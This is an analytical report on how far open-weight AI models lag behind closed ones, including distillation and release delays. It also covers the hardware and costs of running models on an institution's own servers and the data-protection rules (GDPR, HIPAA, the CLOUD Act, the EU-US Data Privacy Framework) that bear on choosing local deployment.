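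Part of the change comes from more efficient training. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a ninth to a twelfth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier, and V3 scored four ECI points higher. DeepSeek also developed GRPO, a way to train a model by trial and error that needs less computation than earlier methods, which used a second large model to estimate how good an answer was likely to be. With GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average.

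But DeepSeek published these methods, so OpenAI and Google can use them too. Epoch AI doubts that smaller developers innovate faster overall. Trying out ideas takes a lot of computing power, and the biggest advances, such as reasoning models, came from developers that had plenty. Those developers also pay better. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

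Copying is easier than inventing, and knowing that something is possible helps. In an example from Epoch AI, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and from little public information. Their version scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with 90% for the original. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and Lambert thinks Chinese developers gain a lot from building openly on each other's work.

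But staff and ideas move in both directions. A developer that learned every detail of a closed model on its release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy other developers' results.

### Distillation

The most contested explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The answers contain worked solutions that would otherwise have taken a lot of expensive trial and error to find.

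Distillation works well, but less so for very small models. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen models, using 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on competition mathematics, close to R1's 79.8%, while one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. A hospital that can only run a very small model is therefore unlikely to get the abilities of a very large one through distillation.

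In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. It also said that distillation is generally legitimate and that leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Google has complained too, and Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to work out what makes it so capable.

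OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in the matter, since they have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the copying model improved. Still, the volume is large enough to matter. MiniMax accounted for at least 10 million exchanges. At an assumed 10,000 tokens each, that is 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1.

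Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer reach similar broad capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. That is about the size of the missing factor in the calculation above, although both numbers are rough. Lambert expects distillation to matter less in future, because models increasingly learn from their own attempts at tasks rather than from a teacher model's answers. Closed developers can also keep their strongest models away from the public, which leaves less for others to copy.

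### What keeps closed developers ahead

Computing power is the most obvious advantage, and it may grow. The largest cloud companies spent $156 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, in line with Epoch AI's projection of $770 billion for the year. Chinese developers can rent foreign chips or smuggle them, but US export controls and a weaker domestic chip industry hold them back. Epoch AI also estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing three- to fourfold. A shortage probably hurts the developers with the fewest chips most, because chips used to serve customers aren't available for research.

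Private data is harder to measure, but closed developers buy more of it and learn from more users. Lambert expects open models to stay closest to closed ones in programming, where public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. For work on patient records and case files, there is little public data, and a computer usually can't check the results.

The gap also depends on whether a few companies decide to publish their models' weights. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but in April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* placed it in the top five of the Intelligence Index, just behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If Meta had published the weights at launch, institutions could have downloaded a model very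 near the frontier.

Meta partly reversed course on 15 October, six months after the closed launch, when *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of an open-weight version with 816 billion parameters. This gave institutions that avoid Chinese models a better option. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that it and another new American model, Reflection's Beam, helped cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. Without those two, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

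Meta kept its stronger new model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. Under such a policy, a developer's open models can trail the frontier even when its closed models match it.

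### Delayed releases

The lag is measured from the day a closed model becomes public, but its developer may have had it for months. Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public had to wait until June for Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay at about 114 days.

Developers spend part of such a delay on safety testing. scaling01 argues that American developers test more thoroughly than Chinese ones, and that this may hide another month of their real lead. If so, some of the apparent recent catching up comes from longer American testing. Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays aren't new, since OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Correcting for the delay would add more to the lag behind GPT-4 than to the lag behind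 Fable 5, so in these two cases longer testing can't explain why catch-up times have fallen.

A held-back model also does not affect the lag until an open model reaches its level. Kimi K3 was well below Mythos Preview in July, so the date used for Mythos made no difference to K3's lag.

### Will the gap close?

People who expect the gap to close mostly extend trend lines. Cloutier and colleagues report halving catch-up times and RedMonk reports shorter cycles, both of which suggest the gap will close. Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that closed developers' competitive advantage is shrinking. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01's fitted curves show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but the analyst's curves for the ECI never cross. Dborin's straight line reached zero on 3 December 2026, when Raschka counted 93 days.

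In February 2026, Lambert argued that the gap would remain stable, with a continued lag of six to nine months by far the most likely outcome. Open developers keep following as closed developers make new and valuable tasks possible. To take the lead, they would need a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold fall in the cost of training. Most general indexes have since shown a lag shorter than six months, though private benchmarks have not. The logarithmic relationship also favors a stable gap, as long as the ratio of closed to open developers' computing power stays about the same.

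If that ratio grows, so should the gap. Epoch AI considers it unlikely that the gap between American and Chinese models will narrow much in the next two or three years, and is less sure about the longer run. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, one of the leading open developers, has said that the gap may be widening. Closed developers can also use more copies of better models for their own research. Epoch AI thought in April that the benefit was perhaps noticeable, but expected it to become much larger within a few years. This is the strongest reason to expect a wider gap, because the advantage would compound even if nobody bought more chips.

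Forecasts can also be too pessimistic about open models. In July, scaling01 used trend lines to project that Chinese models as a group would reach the level of Mythos Preview around March 2027, and that Moonshot AI's models would reach it in late December 2026, with a 90% range starting on 7 November. On 4 November, three days before that range began, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the Progress Index than Fable 5. Fable 5 is roughly level with Mythos Preview on the ECI.

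## What an institution can run on its own hardware

Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the closed frontier, but an institution needs a very large server to hold its 2.8 trillion parameters. Most healthcare institutions can't host even a model with 70 billion parameters, according to *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), a study from Lausanne University Hospital. An institution that runs models locally therefore faces a second gap, between the best open-weight model and the best one that fits on its servers.

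The gap between large and small open models can be wider than the gap between closed and open ones. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from the Belgian chip research centre imec, tested closed and open models on the same 64 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 40 of them, as did the open-weight GLM-5.2 running on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 processors. A smaller open-weight model that fits on one processor solved about a third. With so few tasks, each score is uncertain by about 12 percentage points, but the small model trailed the large ones by more than twice that.

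### How much memory a model needs

Most institutions run models on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. For every token, the processor has to read the parameters it is about to use, so they need to be in the fast memory attached to it. This memory usually limits the choice of model:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory + overhead

A byte is 8 bits, so a billion parameters take up 4 GB at 32 bits each, 2 GB at 16 bits, 1 GB at 8 bits and 0.5 GB at 4 bits.

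The working memory, or KV cache, holds intermediate results for every token in the text so far, so the model doesn't have to recalculate them each time it adds a token. It grows with the length of the text, and each simultaneous user needs a separate one. Software overhead adds a few gigabytes.

Epoch AI used this formula in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025) to find the largest model that fits on a gaming graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory. A text of 8,000 tokens takes about 7 GB of working memory and the software about 2 GB, which leaves room for roughly 40 billion parameters at 4 bits. A second user with a text of the same length would lower the limit to about 29 billion. With a single user and a 20,000-token text, a typical output length for some reasoning models, the limit would be about 25 billion.

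DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs a server. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 671 GB, so it doesn't fit on a common server with eight 80 GB processors, which has 640 GB. At 4 bits it takes up about 336 GB and leaves about 300 GB for users' text. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* gives matching advice for a French model of almost the same size: one server with older A100 or H100 processors is enough at 4 bits, but 8 bits requires newer processors with more memory.

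Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so the formula gives 1.4 TB at 4 bits, but its files total 1.56 TB. According to AMD (2026), Moonshot AI stores 98% of the parameters at 4 bits, and these take up 1,446 GB, including some extra data that the format needs. It stores the other 2% at 16 bits, and these take up 114 GB.

A server with eight B200 processors has about 1.5 TB of memory, so it can't hold K3. imec used eight B300s instead, which have 2.3 TB and cost about 20% more. AMD fitted the model onto eight of its own MI355X processors. On that server, a text of a million tokens takes another 15 GB on every processor, so the server can hold only five or six such texts at once.

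A model that fits into memory can still be slow. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* notes that Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more processors. imec ran it on eight, which supported 16 coding sessions at a time. K3 took a median of 38 minutes per task, roughly eight times as long as Claude Code, imec's closed baseline.

Lausanne University Hospital had a much smaller system, with three graphics cards of 24 GB each, or 72 GB in total. The largest model it tested has 24 billion parameters and would have needed 48 GB at 16 bits. But the cards did not support the 16-bit format in which the developer had published the model, so the software expanded each parameter to 32 bits. The model then needed 96 GB, and the hospital had to put some of its layers in the server's ordinary memory, which is much slower. At 4 bits the same model would have taken up about 13 GB and fitted on one card. The hospital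 avoided quantized models so that quantization would not affect its comparison. (Even at full precision, the models did well only at simple retrieval.)

These examples, together with a few other current models, give a rough guide to what fits where:

| Hardware | Memory | Model that fits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 24–32 GB | Gemma 4 31B, at 4 bits | 31 billion |
| One data-centre processor | 80 GB | gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion |
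| Eight A100s or H100s | 640 GB | GLM-5.3, at 4 bits | 744 billion |
| Eight B300s or MI355Xs | 2.3 TB | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion |

The best open-weight models are also getting larger. Before K3, the largest from China had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, and DeepSeek-R1 had less than half that many. A hospital that bought a 640 GB server in early 2025 could run the best open-weight model of the time at 4 bits, but that server can't hold today's best one.

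Smaller models have improved too, so how much an institution loses by keeping an old server depends on the task. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* (Munim, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI designed to run on a single 80 GB processor, did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 at diagnosing radiology cases.

### Why mixture-of-experts models don't save memory

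Most of the large open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Nearly every layer of Kimi K3 contains 896 blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router that picks 16 of them for each token. The chosen experts and the parts that every token uses add up to 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total. Generating a token therefore takes about as much computation as with an ordinary model of 104 billion parameters.

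But the router picks different experts for the next token. If it picked them at random, a passage of 100 tokens would use more than 80% of the experts in each layer. The server can't predict which experts it will need, and fetching them from slower memory each time would delay every answer, so it has to keep all 896 loaded.

A model that needs a lot of memory suits a cloud provider better than a clinic. The provider spreads the cost of the memory over thousands of customers, whereas a clinic with a dozen users has to buy just as much memory and leaves most of its computing power idle.

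### What quantization costs in accuracy

A 4-bit number can have only 16 different values, so quantization rounds the parameters heavily. To limit the error, the usual formats divide the parameters into small groups and store a scale factor for each group, which fits the 16 values to that group's range. In NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, each group has 16 parameters (Red Hat, 2026). The scale factors are the extra data in Kimi K3's files.

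The loss is usually small at 8 bits, as CAISI's check of GLM-5.2 suggests, but at 4 bits it depends on the task. vLLM's guide *Mistral Large 3* reports that the model's 4-bit version performed about as well as the 8-bit version on most tasks but worse on texts of more than 64,000 tokens, for which the guide recommends 8 bits. The 4-bit version also did slightly worse on images, probably because the developers calibrated it mainly on text.

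About 48,000 words fit in 64,000 tokens, and the complete record of a patient with a long illness can be longer. A hospital that wants summaries of such records should either buy enough memory for the 8-bit version or test the 4-bit version on records of that length.

Red Hat finds that NVFP4 preserves accuracy well in larger models. This finding does little to help institutions with small servers, which need quantization most and have to apply it to small models.

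Developers can reduce the loss by training a model with quantization in mind. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says the company did this for that model from the first stage of fine-tuning onward. The company tested and published the 4-bit version, so an institution that runs it isn't using a degraded copy. But the published size already reflects the savings from 4-bit quantization, so reducing it further would mean going below 4 bits. Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists versions of Mistral Large 4 from 1.06 TB at 8 bits down to 233 GB at about 1 bit. However, Epoch AI warns that extreme quantization tends to reduce quality a lot, and a bank would have to test such a version as if it were a different model.

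### How far behind is a single graphics card?

In an August 2025 study, Epoch AI estimated how far models that fit on one gaming graphics card, which then cost less than $2,500, lagged behind the best models overall. For each of four measures, it fitted one line to the best scores over time of models that fit on the card and another to the best scores of all models, then calculated the average gap between the lines in months.

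| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

The real lag is probably longer. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, and the lag was longest on LM Arena, where users choose between two answers to their own questions. Epoch AI also collected existing scores rather than testing 4-bit versions on a card, so the estimate probably leaves out some loss from quantization. Finally, Epoch AI assumed texts of 8,000 tokens, but many case files are longer.

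Epoch AI had not added a newer estimate to its collection by late November 2026, and the newer evidence is thin. *Self-Hosting LLMs vs API* (2026), published by the hosting company Pulsed Media, put Gemma 4 31B about 50 points behind Claude Opus on LM Arena in April, based on a preliminary score. At that gap, users would prefer Opus about 57% of the time. The frontier rose by 80 points a year in Epoch AI's data, so 50 points would be seven or eight months of progress. Results on imec's programming tasks suggest a much larger gap for difficult work.

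*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicts that a single RTX 5090 gaming card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, at the end of 2027 at the earliest. CAISI puts GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the model on that card would be two years behind the closed frontier, compared with one year in Epoch AI's trend.

### What a million tokens costs

An institution can compare its own server with a service by calculating the cost per million tokens:

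cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ millions of tokens served per hour

The hourly cost covers the server, its power and the staff who run it. It hardly changes with use, because the institution pays for the server even when it is idle. The number of tokens the server produces depends heavily on how many people use it at once. The processors have to read billions of parameters from memory to produce one token for one user. If 50 users are waiting, the processors can use much of the same data for all 50.

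Mistral Large 4 is a useful example because Mistral also sells access to it, at $2.10 per million output tokens. Digital Matters calculates that a rented server with eight processors would have to generate about 17,000 tokens a second around the clock to match that price. This implies a rent of about $129 an hour, and imec found that owning a server costs roughly as much as renting one for the hours it actually works. Staff costs vary widely, so assume a single engineer who costs $150,000 a year, or $17 an hour over the whole year. If the server can reach 17,000 tokens a second, the costs are:

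| Average use | Tokens per hour | Server only, per million | With one engineer, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61.2 million | $2.11 | $2.39 |
| 20% | 12.2 million | $10.54 | $11.93 |

The lower row is the realistic one. imec cites published figures of 15 to 22% for the average use of processors that serve companies' own developers, and considers even 25 to 35% generous for a well-run system. Average use is low because people work in the daytime, but an institution has to buy enough capacity for the busiest hour.

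The rent in this example may be too high for an institution that keeps a server for years. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026), from the data company Ornn, puts the five-year rental price of a B300 at 54% of the one-month price. At that discount, a million tokens at 20% use would cost about $7, still more than three times Mistral's price. An owner also pays for power, but this is a small expense. A 15-kilowatt server costs $2.25 an hour to power at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the price that *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) assumes.

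Moonshot AI's price for Kimi K3 looks easier for a local server to beat, at $15 per million output tokens. At the same $146 an hour for server and engineer, the break-even point is about 2,700 tokens a second. But imec's server generated only 122 tokens a second with 16 coding agents running, or about $330 per million. This comparison favors Moonshot AI by omitting its charge of $3 per million input tokens, and coding agents read far more than they write. Even so, an agent would have to read more than 100 new tokens for each one it wrote before the service became as expensive. For text the service has recently processed, the charge is only $0.30 per million, and the agent would have to read more than 1,000. A larger or better-tuned system would do better than imec's, but it would have to generate tokens much faster to break even.

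Small models are much cheaper to run. Ornn puts the cost of running gpt-oss-120b on rented processors at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens at full use, and $0.29 to $0.98 under more ordinary conditions. The A100, which NVIDIA announced in 2020, was the cheapest processor in both cases. The model uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, so it doesn't need the newest hardware. These cost estimates exclude staff, who can easily cost more than the computing at these prices.

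### When running a model locally is cheaper

Pan and colleagues calculated how long an institution would take to recover the price of its hardware:

months to break even = hardware price ÷ (monthly service bill − monthly power bill)

Break-even times ranged from 0.3 to 69 months. EXAONE 4.0 on a $2,000 gaming card paid for itself in 2.3 months compared with GPT-5, and in 0.3 months compared with Claude 4 Opus, which cost several times as much as GPT-5. Kimi K2 on $240,000 worth of A100s took 69 months to pay for itself compared with GPT-5.

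These figures assume that the hardware runs at full capacity during all working hours and that maintaining it requires no paid staff time. The first assumption matters most for large models. At 20% use, the 69-month payback period becomes almost 29 years. Staff costs matter more for small models. At full capacity, the gaming card saves about $880 a month compared with GPT-5, but a tenth of the engineer's time in the example above costs $1,250 a month, so the card would never pay for itself.

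Falling service prices make it harder for a server to pay for itself. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling by a factor of five to ten a year. If the service bill that a server replaces falls fivefold every year, the server's total savings would equal about seven and a half months of savings at today's rate. A server that needs more than that to pay for itself would never break even. This overstates the problem, because part of the fall comes from better models and software, which an institution can also install on its own server. But hardware prices have risen. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to data centres buying up the same memory chips, and reports that service prices held steady or fell over the same period.

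Running a model locally can still be cheaper if an institution has a lot of work that can wait. A tax office could answer staff questions during the day and sort scanned letters overnight, which raises the server's average use without requiring a bigger one. Sharing the server and engineers across many applications also helps. The consultancy ML6 says an industrial firm with one internal chatbot should not host a 70-billion-parameter model to save on tokens, but a large insurer with several high-volume document workflows may well benefit. The case is strongest when a small model is good enough and the alternative is an expensive closed one.

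It is much harder for an institution to save money by running a model on its own server when the alternative is an open-weight model on someone else's. Ornn found that the cheapest suitable hosted open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. An institution that is allowed to send its data to a hosting company can get that price without buying hardware. Otherwise, the extra cost of its own server is what it pays to keep the data in-house.

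## Why data rules and supervision favour local deployment

Local deployment is seldom compulsory for regulated institutions, but it is often easier to defend. An institution may send most kinds of protected data to an outside company in a prompt if it has the right contract and safeguards, and only a few rules forbid it outright. Advocates of local models often say that regulated data can't leave the building, which is mostly wrong as a statement of law. But some of the conditions depend on court cases and foreign governments, which no contract controls. Beyond confidentiality, supervisors also want to know whether a bank or hospital has tested the model, could carry on without its supplier, and can reconstruct what happened.

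### Health data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Article 9 forbids processing health data, with some exceptions. Hospitals mostly rely on the exception for diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services, which applies only if the people responsible for the data have a duty of secrecy. A hospital that puts a patient's record into a prompt needs an exception that covers the task, even if the model runs on the hospital's own server.

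An outside company that runs the model is normally a processor, meaning it handles the data on the hospital's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor follows the hospital's documented instructions, gets permission before using subcontractors, submits to audits, and deletes or returns the data at the end. A contract can satisfy the rule, but the terms of an ordinary consumer account usually don't. If the provider also trains its own models on the prompts, it is using the data for its own purposes, and the hospital needs a separate legal basis for sharing the data.

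More conditions apply when data leaves the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Without one, the hospital and the provider can sign standard contractual clauses drafted by the Commission. The hospital must also check whether surveillance laws in the other country would undermine the contract's protections.

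Member states may add their own conditions for health data. Under section 393 of Book V of the German Social Code, hospitals and health insurers may use a cloud service for patient data only if it has a C5 security attestation. The processing must also take place in Europe or in a country with an adequacy decision, so standard contractual clauses are not enough. If a German clinic rented Ergo through Bedrock, the global routing could send a request to a country that isn't permitted, but the clinic could download Ergo instead.

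### Health data under HIPAA

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) relies even more on contracts. A company that handles identifiable patient data for a hospital is a "business associate" and must sign a business associate agreement before it receives any. The agreement limits what the company may do with the data and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' guidance on cloud computing (2016), these rules apply even to a company that stores only encrypted data and has no key. The same guidance lets hospitals store patient data outside the United States if they consider the location in their risk analysis.

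A doctor who pastes a patient's record into a personal chatbot account breaks the rules, even if nobody reads the record, but could lawfully send it to the same model under the hospital's agreement with the provider.

The federal regulation 42 CFR Part 2 protects the records of addiction treatment programs more strictly than HIPAA protects other records, but it still lets a program use an outside contractor under a written agreement. Institutions can therefore choose either a local or a remote model under both HIPAA and Part 2.

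### Professional secrecy and legal privilege

Doctors and lawyers also have duties of secrecy that are older than data protection law. Section 203 of the German Criminal Code makes it an offence for them to reveal a secret they learned in their work, punishable by up to a year in prison. Before 2017, a German doctor who let an IT company see patient records without consent risked committing this offence. Parliament then amended the section to let professionals share secrets with outside helpers as far as the work requires, if they bind the helpers to secrecy. The professional code for lawyers also lets them use a service abroad only if secrets there have comparable protection, unless the particular secret doesn't need it.

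American lawyers have a duty of confidentiality too. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) advises them to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into an AI tool that learns from what users type. A general consent clause in the engagement letter isn't enough.

Legal privilege is a different protection, which keeps communications between lawyer and client out of court. Clients can lose it by sharing the communications with outsiders. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. The defendant had used Claude without instructions from a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data to the authorities. Running a model on his own computer would have avoided the problem with the privacy policy, but the exchanges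 still wouldn't have been with a lawyer. The ruling is less relevant to a law firm that uses a closed model under a confidentiality agreement, because a lawyer is directing the work.

### Classified information

US contractors may process classified information only on systems that the government has authorized for that level of secrecy, and no agreement with an ordinary cloud service can replace that authorization. The rule still allows closed models. In 2024, Microsoft installed GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud with no internet connection. But few institutions give a developer enough business to get a closed model installed on an isolated network. For a small defence contractor, an open-weight model may be the only one available.

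### American court orders and European data

Many European institutions worry more about what a foreign government can force a provider to do with their data than about what the provider will choose to do with it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and computing providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, regardless of where they store it. Investigators generally still need a warrant from a judge to get the content of communications.

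Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court order to transfer personal data has legal force in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The article allows for other legal grounds, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists of the national regulators, found in 2019 that these would rarely cover a CLOUD Act warrant. A provider that receives such a warrant for a European patient's data may have to break either American or European law. The CLOUD Act offers a special procedure for challenging these warrants, but only if the other country has an agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have signed one, and the EU began negotiating in 2019.

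A hospital's contract with its provider can't rule out US access to patient data, because the contract doesn't bind an American court. In June 2025 a senior lawyer at Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without French approval. The lawyer added that this had not happened. The risk therefore seems small for any one institution, but the provider can't rule it out.

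Encryption protects data less in cloud AI than in cloud storage. A hospital that stores files in a cloud can keep the only key, so the cloud company has nothing readable to hand over. But a company that runs a model on a prompt normally has to decrypt the prompt first. It can reduce the risk of disclosure by deleting the text immediately afterwards, since a court can't order it to produce what it no longer has.

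Local deployment solves the problem more completely, even with an American model. If a German hospital downloads Ergo, Amazon never receives the prompts and so cannot disclose them. A German bank with a branch in New York would be less protected, because American courts can order the bank itself to hand over data.

### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework

The current adequacy decision for the United States, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from 2023. It covers only companies that sign up to its rules, which numbered more than 3,700 in November 2026. The framework was still in force then, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). A hospital can therefore use it to send data to a participating American provider today, but it is much less certain that the hospital will still be able to do so in three years.

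The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two earlier arrangements for transferring personal data to the US, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both rulings to American surveillance practices that did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress. In September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed the first challenge to the current framework, brought by the French politician Philippe Latombe, who appealed on 31 October. The challenge concerns bulk data collection by US intelligence agencies and the independence of the Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance.

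A second threat arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. The privacy group noyb, whose founder Max Schrems brought the two earlier cases, counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb argues that the whole framework has collapsed, and that the review court is no safer because its independence depends on an executive order that the president can change.

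The officials responsible for the framework disagree. Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce expects the ruling to have no practical effect, Duball reports, because the FTC can still enforce the law and most complaints never reach the agency. Propp and Swire, two American legal scholars, argue that the ruling does not undo the redress mechanism for surveillance complaints.

noyb's headline is premature, because the framework stays valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court of Justice annuls it. But the concern is not just an activist's. In EDPB's *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a letter to the Commission, the European regulators point out that the adequacy decision explicitly relies on the rule that the president can remove FTC commissioners only for specified reasons. That rule no longer exists. Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new challenge in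 August, though they had not filed it by 19 November.

The consequences of an annulment would depend on the Court's reasons. If it objected only to the FTC's lack of independence, institutions could switch to standard contractual clauses, which other bodies oversee. If it objected to American surveillance, the clauses would be vulnerable too, because the same surveillance laws apply whichever document permits the transfer. In either case, a German hospital could no longer have its data processed in the United States, since section 393 does not accept the clauses. This risk is a sensible reason to prefer a local model, or at least a provider that processes everything in Europe, for a system meant to last five years.

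### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A provider can also lose control of its customers' data through a lawsuit that doesn't involve those customers. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and within days refused to narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. OpenAI could no longer delete the affected users' logs on its normal schedule, even though those users weren't parties to the case.

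OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), but the company had to keep what it had already set aside. In an October update, OpenAI (2025) said that it still held some user data from April to September, that only a small legal and security team could see that data, and that it no longer had to retain conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

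The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations after removing identifying details, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. In March 2026 the judge ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. Removing names doesn't always make a long medical or legal conversation anonymous, since the story itself may identify the person.

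For regulated institutions, this case is weaker evidence that deletion promises are unsafe than people often claim. The order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers, and API users with a zero-data-retention agreement, according to FAUN.dev's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, a summary of OpenAI's statement. A hospital with one of these contracts was therefore unaffected, unless its staff used personal accounts. The excluded API users were protected because OpenAI had no logs of their prompts to preserve.

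An institution with its own server can also be ordered to preserve its logs, but it would at least be a party to the case, or directly connected to it, and could contest the order's scope.

### Law, policy and caution

These rules leave few cases in which the law itself requires data to stay on site, fewer than in the past. Until 2022, Bavarian hospitals could outsource the processing of most medical data not needed for administration only to other hospitals. Bavaria then allowed other processors to do this work under conditions. Internal policies tend to outlast the laws behind them, so a hospital that still forbids all outside processing may be doing so because of a law that has since changed.

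| Limit | Where it comes from | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| No classified files on ordinary cloud services | Law | A system authorized for that level of secrecy |
| No German patient data on a cloud service without a C5 attestation | Law | An attested service in a permitted country |
| No federal tax data on foreign servers, for US state tax offices | Federal tax agency's security rules | An approved cloud service inside the United States |
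| JPMorgan's restriction on ChatGPT in 2023 | Company policy | The bank's own approval |
| Bonn radiologists' preference for local models | Caution | Terms and controls that the hospital trusts |

JPMorgan restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT in February 2023. In 2024 it began giving them an internal assistant that used OpenAI's models. By then the bank had a contract and technical controls, and no change in the law on customer data explains the shift.

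In *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the Bonn radiologists Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026) say that closed models raise "data protection and governance concerns" because they typically have to run on a company's external servers. They call local models attractive for hospitals that prioritise control over data, which is weaker than saying that hospitals have a legal duty to use them. They were cautious in their own experiment, sending GPT-5 and Gemini 100 examination requests that a radiologist had invented from real cases, without any patient information.

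This caution is reasonable, because a hospital can move a task from its own server to a cloud service later if the law becomes clearer, but it can't take back records it has already sent. In the meantime, though, it may use a weaker model. Managers should understand that the law hasn't made this choice for them, so that they weigh the weaker model against the risk of sending records out.

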